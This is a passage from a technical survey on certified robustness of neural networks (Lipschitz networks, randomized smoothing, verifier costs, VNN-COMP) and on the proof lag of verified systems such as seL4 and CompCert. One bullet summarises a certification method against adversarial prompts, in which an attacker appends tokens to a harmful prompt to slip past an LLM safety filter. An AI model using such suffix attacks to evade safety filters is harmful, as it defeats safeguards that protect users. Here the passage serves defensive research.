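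Emmanouilidis and colleagues also report 78.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5 for their own method. Their radius formula divides by the Lipschitz constant of a pretrained network, which they estimate by sampling. Sampling can underestimate the constant, which would make the radius too large, so these figures are not proven.

HyCAS combines Lipschitz layers with random noise inside the network. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it surpasses earlier certified defences, but the paper's main comparison leaves out diffusion-based methods. On ImageNet, HyCAS certified 55.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1, well below the 64.4% and 52.4% for denoised smoothing.

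Some of the paper's other figures are also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Its version of LOT, an older Lipschitz network, certifies 48.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, but Hu and colleagues list LOT at 49.5% for a radius of only 0.28. Dhar and colleagues also state that a stack of blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, has a constant of at most 2. Under the usual rule, the constants multiply, so two such blocks could reach 4.

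### The dispute over an inherent trade-off

If robustness and accuracy conflict by nature, better methods can reduce the loss but not eliminate it. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues' *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) as a theoretical argument that they do conflict. In a simplified version of the argument, the label is +1 or −1, and one input feature, also +1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. Each of a hundred weaker features equals 0.3 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weaker features cancels most of the noise and gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can turn an average of 0.3 into −0.3 and reverse the answer. A classifier that has to withstand this attacker must rely on the first feature, whose sign the attacker cannot change, and so is right only 95% of the time.

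Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that common image datasets don't have this structure. They found that images with different labels are more than twice as far apart as the radii that researchers usually test. The regions around these images therefore don't overlap, so a classifier could in principle label all of them correctly, even under attack. They concluded that the loss comes from training methods.

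Both arguments can be correct, because they concern different data. Emmanouilidis and colleagues summarize a theorem by Pal and colleagues that gives more general conditions for a robust classifier to exist. Each class must be concentrated in a small part of the space of possible pictures. If these parts also stay separate when each grows by twice the radius, a robust classifier is sure to exist, but it may still be hard to find. Yang and colleagues' result concerns pictures already in the data set, but a network has to learn from some of them how to label others.

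The teacher in AD-CERT suggests that the loss from certifiable training is not inherent in the data. At 8/255, it is 20 points more accurate than the student on clean images and 5 points more accurate under attack, with the same design and training data. Unless much stronger attacks would defeat the teacher, better networks than the student exist, but present tools cannot certify them. The drop from about 90% to 73.55% in adversarial training is harder to interpret. VanillaBench includes two models that exceed their undefended counterparts by about 0.4 points each, but one counterpart has a related design rather than the same one, and the other was trained with an older recipe.

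Experiments with larger networks and more data also suggest that some of the loss is avoidable. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with and without additional pictures from a diffusion model:

| Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean | l2 36/255 | l2 72/255 | l2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
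| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Enlarging the network alone raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, apparently because the network overfit the training images. Adding generated images to the training data reversed this drop and raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter network by 11.6 points at a radius of 108/255. The largest network's clean accuracy, 92.7%, is close to that of an undefended network, but its certificates cover much smaller changes than an l∞ radius of 8/255 does.

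Extra data was similarly valuable on ImageNet. The certified accuracy of BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, rose from 37.6% to 40.7% at 36/255 when its developers added generated images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% without generated images but used about 23 times as many parameters, though its clean accuracy was also almost five points higher.

Larger models still achieve higher certified accuracy at larger radii, but the gains are slow. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at radius 1, doubling the width of LipNeXt, which roughly quadruples its parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling the width again raised it to 30.0%. Adding layers stopped helping at about 64 layers. If each further quadrupling of parameters added the same three to four points, LipNeXt would need several thousand times as many parameters to match the accuracy that smoothing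 reaches on all 1,000 classes.

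## Compute needed to certify a neural network

Certified classifiers are less accurate and need extra computing time at three stages. Training takes longer if a verifier is to succeed afterwards. Researchers then certify a test set once to measure certified accuracy. In use, each certificate covers only one image, so a user who wants a guarantee for every new image has to run the certification each time. With randomized smoothing, this last stage soon takes more computing time than the other two.

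### Training

Standard training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch of images. Melis and colleagues call the time this takes T. IBP takes 2T because it tracks both ends of every range. Adversarial training with M attack steps takes (M + 1)T, and methods that combine attacks with IBP take (M + 2)T. AD-CERT adds one forward pass through the teacher. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it used one attack step, so each batch took a little over 3T. At 2/255, it used eight steps, so each batch took a little over 10T, of which the attacks took 8T.

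The weights of Lipschitz networks have to remain orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, but an ordinary training step would destroy this property. Most earlier designs rebuilt such matrices from unrestricted ones throughout training. LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation. Calculating the rotation exactly is slow, but training steps are so small that Hu and colleagues can usually approximate it with the first few terms of a series, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors build up, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

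The table gives ImageNet training times on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. The largest model was trained on two such machines, and Hu and colleagues converted its time to the equivalent for one machine.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 20 times as many parameters as LiResNet but takes only 1.7 times as long. Number formats explain part of the difference. LipNeXt trains reliably with 16-bit numbers, while LiResNet needs 32-bit numbers and BRONet needs complex numbers, which current GPUs handle less efficiently. The comparison includes no undefended network, so it does not measure the overhead of certifiable training on ImageNet.

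Smoothing can use an ordinary classifier, but fine-tuning it improves the results. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports that fine-tuning took about 8 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs for CIFAR-10 and 51 hours on four RTX A6000s for ImageNet. Dual smoothing, which chooses a noise level for each image, needs examples of good choices to learn from. Sun and colleagues had to certify a whole data set at three noise levels to produce them, which was the most compute-intensive part of their training. Training took about 19.5 hours in total on one RTX 4090 for CIFAR-10 and 115.8 hours for ImageNet, where they spread the certification over 128 GPUs.

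### Branch and bound on a small network

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label or finds one that does. The best-known is α,β-CROWN, which Melis and colleagues used. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how it works. The input x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the network calculates

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
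- margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

The label is safe if the margin stays above zero for every x in the range.

1. **Intervals.** h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so IBP gives a margin of at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. This proves nothing. The bound combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although no single x produces both.

2. **Straight lines.** CROWN bounds each neuron by a line in x, which preserves the connection between the two. h₂ is never above 0.25(x + 1), the line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. h₁ is never below αx, for any α from 0 to 1. The margin is therefore at least (α − 0.25)x − 0.15. The verifier adjusts α to make the worst case as good as possible, which here means α = 0.25 and a bound of −0.15. This is better, but still negative.

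3. **Branching.** h₁ is "unstable", which means that its input can be negative or positive. The verifier splits the problem at that point. If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0. The input of h₂ is then at most −0.5, so h₂ = 0 as well, and the margin is 0.1. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ is never above 0.5x, so the margin is at least 0.5x + 0.1, which is again at least 0.1.

Both branches are positive, so the proof is complete. The second branch succeeded even though h₂ was still unstable there. If a branch fails, the verifier splits another neuron within it and continues until it has proved every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time.

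In a large network, the verifier usually splits neurons deep inside, where a condition such as "this neuron is off" does not translate into a simple range for the input. β-CROWN adds the condition to the calculation as a penalty with an adjustable weight β. The verifier can then bound many branches together on a GPU instead of passing each one to a slower general-purpose solver.

Each unstable neuron can double the number of branches a verifier may have to check, so with 50 of them there can be up to 2⁵⁰ branches, about 10¹⁵. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, and the known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved that every method must. In practice, the time depends mainly on how many splits the verifier needs, and training can reduce that number.

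### Certifying a test set

To avoid branching where possible, Melis and colleagues first discarded images that the network misclassified or whose classification AutoAttack could change. They tried IBP, CROWN and CROWN with adjusted α on the rest, and used branch and bound only when these failed. Branch and bound could run for up to 400 seconds, within a total limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The times below are for a 40-gigabyte slice of an A100 GPU and test sets of 10,000 images.

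| Test | Training | Certifying the test set | Average per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3 hours | 13 minutes | 0.08 seconds |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 hours | 14.8 hours | 5.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 hours | 72.5 hours | 26 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 hours | 9.9 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 24.9 hours | 42.8 hours | 15 seconds |

In four of the five tests, certification took longer than training. A few hard images probably account for much of the certification time. At 8/255, the attacks failed on 85 images that the verifier could not certify. If the verifier spent its full 400 seconds of branching on each, these images took 34,000 of the 35,800 seconds. At 2/255, there were 331 such images, which on the same assumption took about half of that test's certification time. A shorter limit would therefore reduce certification time considerably and lose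 only the certificates that branch and bound would have found after the new limit.

In every test, the verifier certified at least 90% of the pictures that reached it. But for the adversarially trained teachers, it verified none of the first ten samples within 1,000 seconds in any of the five tests. At 8/255, about 4,200 test pictures withstood attacks on the teacher. Spending 1,000 seconds on each would take 49 days on the same hardware and quite possibly certify none of them.

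Melis and colleagues did little tuning of AD-CERT's settings because each trial required a long verification run, so more computing might have improved accuracy somewhat.

### Time limits in the verification competition

Developers of these tools compete every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest edition, whose results the organizers presented in July. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours, although the report lists two benchmarks with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The 3,618 problems had an average limit of 147 seconds.

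| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

α,β-CROWN came first of thirteen tools. Second was vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The eight best tools all ran on a cloud machine with an A10G GPU. In ninth place was SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and tries CROWN with and without adjusted α, but never branches. It entered every benchmark and several of its rivals did not, which helped its ranking.

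The ranking shows how the tools compare with one another, not what share of the problems they can solve. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for running out of time and −150 for a wrong answer. The organizers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A tool with a score of 100 may therefore have solved every problem, or only slightly more than the others. The time limits also exclude the work of adjusting a tool to each benchmark. In the previous edition, participants had to choose their settings before the organizers published the final test sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

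### How many noisy copies a radius needs

Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it needs no branching, but it must run the network many times. It first runs the network on a small batch of noisy copies of the input to find the likely most common label, then on a much larger batch to measure how often that label occurs.

Suppose all n copies in the second batch get the same label. If the true probability of that label is p, the chance of this result is pⁿ. For 99.9% confidence, the method can rule out any p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, so the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). With 1,000 copies, this bound is 0.9931 and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.9931) = 2.46σ.

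| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much compute and increases the radius by about 55%. The remaining uncertainty, 1 − p, is about 6.9/n, so it shrinks a hundredfold. But the tails of a normal distribution are so thin that a hundredfold smaller probability lies only 1.35 standard deviations further out.

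This limit explains why denoised smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified no ImageNet pictures at a radius of 2 in the previous section. That radius is 4σ, and certifying it would take about 218,000 copies in perfect agreement. With more noise, the same radius requires far fewer copies, but accuracy falls.

Extra copies help even less when the vote is divided. If 90% of copies agree, the radius cannot exceed 1.28σ, however many copies are used. A thousand copies give a radius of about 1.11σ, and 100,000 give 1.26σ, an improvement of about 14%.

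### Seconds per image

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives randomized smoothing times for an A100 and two small devices, and *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives times for one RTX 3080. The rows with a denoiser come from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*.

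| Data set | Noisy copies | Denoiser | Hardware | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | No | A100 | 9.8 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | No | RTX 3080 | 5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | No | Jetson Orin Nano | 92 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 100,000 | No | Raspberry Pi 4 | 11.5 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | Yes | Seven RTX 2080 Ti | 9 minutes |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | No | A100 | 123.5 seconds |
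| ImageNet | 50,000 | No | RTX 3080 | 200 seconds |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | Yes | Eight RTX 3090 | 4 minutes |

Certifying one ImageNet picture takes 123.5 seconds on an A100, so a service that received one picture per second would need about 124 A100s to certify them all. Without smoothing, each picture would need a single pass, which takes about a millisecond at this rate.

A denoiser adds compute to every copy. On the RTX 3080, one ImageNet copy took 4 milliseconds. With the denoiser, it took 24 milliseconds of GPU time if the eight GPUs worked on separate pictures, or 192 if they shared one. The paper's description is unclear on which they did. GPU time per copy was therefore 6 to 48 times higher with the denoiser, though the classifiers and GPUs also differed. Methods that denoise in many steps need even more compute. Shpilevskiy and colleagues use up to 20 steps per copy, so 10,000 copies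 can require 200,000 passes through the diffusion model.

One way to avoid this extra computation is to train a single network to both denoise and classify. The model in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) certifies an ImageNet image using 10,000 noisy copies in 53 seconds, compared with 80 seconds for standard smoothing without a denoiser. The paper also reports higher certified accuracy than earlier diffusion-based methods, especially at large radii.

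### Certificates from a single pass

A Lipschitz certificate needs almost no computing beyond the prediction itself. The network's Lipschitz constant is the same for every picture, so the developer calculates it once, or fixes it at 1 by design. For each new picture, the user runs the network once to get the scores and calculates the certified radius from them.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, applied Lipschitz networks to classifiers that return a set of possible labels, guaranteed to contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. Making that guarantee hold under attack had previously required smoothing or a verifier. With a Lipschitz network, the overhead was negligible even on ImageNet.

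An earlier method, VRCP-C, runs a verifier on a fixed set of calibration pictures before release. It uses the results to loosen the threshold for including labels, so that the label sets are large enough for the guarantee to hold under attack. This verification is done only once, and new pictures need none. The drawback is that the guarantee applies to the average over many pictures, not to each one.

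### Faster smoothing

Because smoothing certifies far more ImageNet pictures than Lipschitz networks do, other researchers have tried to keep its accuracy and remove most of the runs. Lin and colleagues timed several of these methods on an A100, with a standard budget of 100,000 samples:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 9.8 seconds | 123.5 seconds | – |
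| Betting confidence sequences | 1.2 seconds | 24.9 seconds | At most 0.6 points of certified accuracy |
| Accelerated smoothing | 0.4 seconds | 6.2 seconds | The formal guarantee |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 0.7 seconds | 10.8 seconds | A bound on the real network's votes |

Václav Voráček's betting method keeps the guarantee and was 8 times faster than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and 5 times faster on ImageNet. It uses a confidence sequence, a statistical bound that stays valid however often one checks the results, so sampling can stop as soon as there is enough evidence.

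*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the votes in one pass, regardless of the number of copies. However, this prediction does not provide a bound on the votes. Lin and colleagues report that preparing the training examples also took 180 to 190 hours.

Laplace-bridged smoothing runs the network once on the clean picture and calculates how sensitive the network's internal features are to small changes. From this it estimates how noise would spread the scores, and approximates the result with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes much less computation than running the network for each one. The speed-up is greatest on weak hardware. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the time for one picture fell from 691 seconds to 1.4, a 494-fold speed-up.

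The results of Lin and colleagues give reason to doubt their claim that Laplace-bridged smoothing preserves formal guarantees. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, standard smoothing certified 0.8% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, and Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 81.1%. Standard smoothing measures the network's votes accurately with 100,000 noisy copies, so its low figure means that the network fails on noisy pictures. The radius formula applies only to those measured votes. Laplace-bridged smoothing relies on an approximation that assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical l2 length of about 28. The paper's theorem covers only the last step, from the estimated scores to the Dirichlet distribution, and the radius does not account for error in that step or in estimating the scores.

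Latent-space certificates need no sampling during use. Emmanouilidis and colleagues use a pretrained encoder to turn the image into a shorter list of numbers, and describe each class as an ellipsoid in that space. A formula then gives the certified radius from the image's position relative to the ellipsoids, so certification takes one pass through the encoder and a little arithmetic. They also prove that certified accuracy falls only gradually if the classes do not quite have the assumed shape. However, they only estimate the encoder's Lipschitz constant, because a proven bound would usually make the certified radius tiny.

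## Features and scale that verified systems lack

Speed comparisons use work that both systems can do, so they leave out anything the verified system cannot do. Suppose a verified kernel is as fast as its rival on one processor core, but its proof covers only one core. On a four-core machine, with work that divides evenly, a user who insists on the proof gets a quarter of the rival's throughput. A single-core benchmark would show none of this 300% overhead in running time.

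Coverage and proof lag measure how far verified systems trail in features. Coverage is the share of available features that have a proof, and proof lag is the time between a feature's first release and its proof. Both are inexact, because coverage depends on how one counts features, and a feature without a proof yet gives only a minimum lag.

### seL4

seL4 runs on Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors, on one core or several, with either of two schedulers. The older scheduler gives each task a priority. The newer one, called MCS (for "mixed-criticality systems"), can also limit a task's processor time. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100 milliseconds. If the loop has the highest priority, it can block the network driver for 20 milliseconds, and packets may get lost. With MCS, the driver can interrupt the loop but use at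 most 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves 80% of the processor free.

The table compares release dates with the dates when engineers finished proving the C code correct. It combines dates from seL4's change log, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* and a timeline in Sillitoe's *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026).

| Feature | Available since | C code proved | Proof lag |
|---|---|---|---|
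| 64-bit x86 | Before September 2017 | 2018 | Probably 1 to 2 years |
| 64-bit RISC-V | April 2018 | June 2020 | 2 years |
| 64-bit Arm | Before September 2017 | 2024 | More than 6 years |
| MCS on RISC-V | November 2019 | By July 2026 | Almost 7 years |
| MCS on 64-bit Arm | November 2019 | In progress | 7 years so far |
| Several cores, 32-bit Arm | Before September 2017 | In progress | More than 9 years so far |
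| Virtual machines on x86 | Before September 2017 | No | More than 9 years so far |

Security proofs take even longer. Heiser (2022) dates the proof that the seL4 kernel protects confidentiality on RISC-V to December 2021, 18 months after the proof of the C code. The same proof for 64-bit Arm came in the second half of 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

MCS changed large parts of the kernel. Engineers finished the first of its two proof steps in January 2022. The second covers about 500 C functions. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* shows that this second step depended partly on donations, so some of the delay came from waiting for money. A March 2026 copy of the Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gave the third quarter of 2027 as the target for completion. The RISC-V proof was ready about a year before that date, although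 the target may have included other processors.

A kernel that runs on several cores is harder to verify. Lewis (2024) distinguishes three kinds of concurrency that multiple cores introduce: programs on two cores can run at the same time, a program can run alongside the kernel, and two cores can be inside the kernel together. The current proofs assume that nothing else happens while the kernel runs. The plan is to verify a "multikernel", in which each core has its own copy of the kernel and the copies share very little. The roadmap schedules this for the third quarter of 2028. For now, according to seL4's list of caveats, the multicore version is generally stable but unverified, and the combination of several cores with MCS is experimental.

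Some of the message times given earlier also come from unproved code. seL4's performance page lists builds with the fastpath switched on. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, however, the x86 proof leaves the fastpath out, and the RISC-V proof of it was unfinished in May 2026. On the RISC-V board, MCS raises the time for a call from 744 to 764 cycles, but it raises the time for sending a signal from 1,177 to 3,994.

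### Counting seL4's configurations

seL4's proof coverage looks high when measured by number of boards. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists 27 physical Arm boards, all with matching proof configurations. Of the nine RISC-V entries that aren't simulators, one has a matching proof configuration. Most of the Arm coverage is recent. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) marks only three of 22 Arm boards as verified a year earlier, though other seL4 Foundation slides from 2024 counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified.

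Verification covers close to none of seL4's possible configurations. Klein estimates that the build options allow about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) different kernels. The C preprocessor applies these options by cutting and replacing text before compilation, and the proof starts from the result, so the proof assistant treats every combination as a different program. Even a different constant can stop a proof from carrying over. If the highest interrupt number on one board is 187, the preprocessed code contains only "187", and the proof does not apply to a board with another number.

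Klein's team replaced such constants with small functions that return the number, so a proof can work for any value with the right properties. They also turned some on/off options into ordinary "if" statements, so one proof can handle both cases. The compiler still removes the unused branch, so the binary is unchanged. Klein thinks covering all 1.1 trillion kernels is achievable.

Bugs found in seL4 give some idea of how much the missing proofs matter. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but several in the multicore and virtualization code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash in x86 virtualization that was more than eight years old. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a more serious bug, which let a malicious virtual machine and its manager run their own code inside the kernel. That release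 also fixed a crash that affected verified 32-bit Arm kernels, because their proof assumes that cache-management instructions work. Some of the release's fixes came out of the MCS proofs. Anthropic reported several of the issues fixed in version 17.0.0, which also concerned code outside the proofs.

### CompCert

Every optimization and code generator in CompCert has a proof when it is released, so users have to wait for the proof before they get the feature, and this delay leaves CompCert behind GCC.

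According to its manual, CompCert accepts nearly all of the 1999 C standard and many features of the 2011 standard. It generates code for PowerPC, Arm, x86 and RISC-V, while GCC supports dozens of processor families. The CompCert dates below come from its release history.

| Feature | GCC | CompCert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit fields | 1980s | November 2021, with proof | More than 30 years |
| 64-bit x86 | 2002 | February 2017 | 15 years |
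| 64-bit Arm | March 2013 | September 2019 | 6.5 years |
| RISC-V | May 2017 | August 2017 | 3 months |
| C++ | 1980s | No | More than 35 years so far |
| Automatic use of vector instructions | April 2005 | No | 21 years so far |
| Link-time optimization | April 2010 | No | 16 years so far |

RISC-V shows that a proof need not cause a long delay. Supporting a new processor requires a new final compiler stage, but most of the earlier stages and their proofs stay the same. Given the bit-field entry, the customer in the first section's example would no longer have to remove bit fields.

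The features in the last two rows affect speed, but the earlier comparisons mostly did not measure their effects. GCC began to use vector instructions automatically at -O2 only in 2022, so Monniaux and Six's 2021 comparison at that level did not include them. Link-time optimization treats a whole program as one unit, which lets the compiler inline a function from another file, whereas CompCert compiles each file separately.

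Regulatory approval can add another delay. Airbus could not yet use CompCert when Bedin França and colleagues tested it in 2011 and 2012. In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced that the compiler had been qualified for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, a manufacturer could count its use of a verified compiler towards certifying critical flight software.

### Neural networks

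Verified neural networks mainly lack size. The largest network listed earlier from the 2026 verification competition is VGGNet16, a 2014 design with 138 million parameters. LipNeXt has about two billion, but only because its design allows certification with almost no extra computation. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 500 times as many as LipNeXt and 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

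The type of network also matters. Nearly all language models are transformers, which compute how much each word should influence another by multiplying two numbers that both depend on the input. Interval bounds don't account for the connection between these numbers, as in the earlier subtraction example. If both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, the bounds on their product, x², are −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The network then applies an exponential function, which can magnify the error, and repeats the process in every layer.

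In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi and colleagues certified transformers with up to three layers. They proved that a sentence keeps its label when the numbers representing one or two of its words change slightly. The changed numbers need not represent any real word. The competition's sentence classifiers are not transformers. They can be very small because a separate language model, which the proof does not cover, first converts the sentence into a short list of numbers.

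For full-size language models, researchers have instead proved properties of a filter or sampling rule around the model, or estimated how often it behaves well:

- **Harmful prompts with added text.** Kumar and colleagues, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), run a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened copies of it. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), one of the 21 versions is the original prompt. The certificate says that if the filter flags the original, the procedure also flags the attacked version. It does not cover rewording, or harmful prompts that the filter misses in the first place.
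- **Answers outside a permitted subject.** Emde and colleagues' *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) adds a small guide model trained only on the permitted subject. The system rejects an answer if the main model finds it much more likely than the guide does. For any prompt, this limits the probability of a given answer to a known multiple of the guide's probability for it. An answer on the right subject can still be false or harmful.
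- **Bias.** Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), draw prompts from a specified distribution, vary the demographic group mentioned and check the answers for bias. The result is a range that contains the probability of unbiased answers with a stated confidence. It applies to that distribution of prompts and to the bias detector used, and gives no guarantee for a single answer.

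These methods work with very large models because they use only the model's outputs or probabilities. None of them proves that the model pursues the right goal, tells the truth or writes correct code.

### What a code change does to a proof

Proofs also make it slower to change a system after its first release. seL4's proof relies on invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. Renaming a variable breaks some proof steps, but they are easy to repair. If a change makes an invariant false, engineers have to find a weaker one that is still true and then recheck every function whose proof used the old one, including functions that nobody edited.

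The original paper on the proof, *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2009), reported the effort for three changes:

| Change | Size | Proof repair |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
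| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The third change took 17% as much effort as the original proof because it broke basic assumptions. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under strict conditions, but the new ones are created with a message and deleted after use. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor predictor of how much work it takes to repair the proof.

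The amount of proof to maintain has also grown. According to Heiser, the first functional proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 8,500 lines of C, while the proofs now total well over a million lines for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. A change that affects several processor types may require repairs to several sets of proofs. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, plans to make MCS the default only once all the existing proofs also cover it.

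Developers sometimes avoid a change because it would require changes to the proofs. One of seL4's constants gives the upper limit of the memory available to programs. The limit itself is a usable address on some processors but not on others. Making the constant consistent across processors would have broken existing programs and required changes to the proofs, so version 16.0.0 kept the old constant, marked it as outdated and added a new one.

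A guarantee can also lapse because something outside the system changes. Blackham and colleagues bounded seL4's worst-case interrupt delay on an Arm processor. Heiser reports that Arm then stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and Sillitoe adds that the analysis tool was no longer maintained. By about 2017, nobody could reproduce the result. Sillitoe's team is now rebuilding the analysis for RISC-V. AI systems that write proofs may make code proofs easier to repair, but they cannot supply timing data that a manufacturer does not publish.

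### Small by choice

seL4's developers deliberately left file systems, network code and device drivers out of the kernel, so not every missing feature is a cost of verification. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020) trace this design principle to the L4 kernels of the mid-1990s, long before anyone verified one. Keeping features outside the kernel limits the damage their faults can do. Heiser contrasts seL4 with mainstream systems of tens of millions of lines of code, and cites about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

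Small size also makes the proof feasible. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with a specification twice as large would take about four times the work. Splitting the kernel into independent modules would reduce the effort, but the functions of a minimal kernel depend too much on one another for this to work.

CompCert's users similarly lose little from its missing features, because many safety-critical projects already restrict themselves to MISRA C, a set of rules that forbids risky parts of C. CompCert supports everything the 2004 version of those rules allows and some features they forbid, such as recursive functions.

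However, this argument does not explain the long delays between releasing features and verifying them. seL4's developers judged that MCS and multicore support belonged in the kernel, and released both features years before they could prove them correct. Minimality also makes seL4 harder to use. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and acknowledges that most successful products so far came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several of their graduates. LionsOS and other systems built on seL4 now supply many of the services the kernel lacks, and the proofs for LionsOS are due in 2027.

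## Proof written once and proof for every output

Many of the delays described in the previous section occurred because people had to write the proofs, and few people can. Language models now do much of this work, so proofs take far less human effort. Whether a proof is worth the effort still depends on how often people use the program it covers.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

In 2009, seL4's developers published a detailed account of their labour:

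| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, with design, documentation and testing | 2 person-years |
| Setting up the translation of the prototype into Isabelle | 3 person-months |
| C code | 2 person-months |
| Proof methods, tools and libraries | 9 person-years |
| Proof that the prototype matches the specification | 8 person-years |
| Proof that the C code matches the prototype | Less than 3 person-years |

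The last three rows add up to about 20 person-years, nine times what it took to design, write and test the kernel. That work produced 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Trustworthy Systems adds that the proof does not cover 1,200 lines of boot code, and excluding them from the count raises the ratio to 27.

The first proof step involved over 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in that step, or more than six person-years. One invariant requires every reference the kernel might use to point to an object of the expected type. This is easy to state but hard to prove for operations that delete objects or reuse their memory.

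The first step of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the prototype's formal version, and about half of these changes fixed bugs. Testing and early use had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144.

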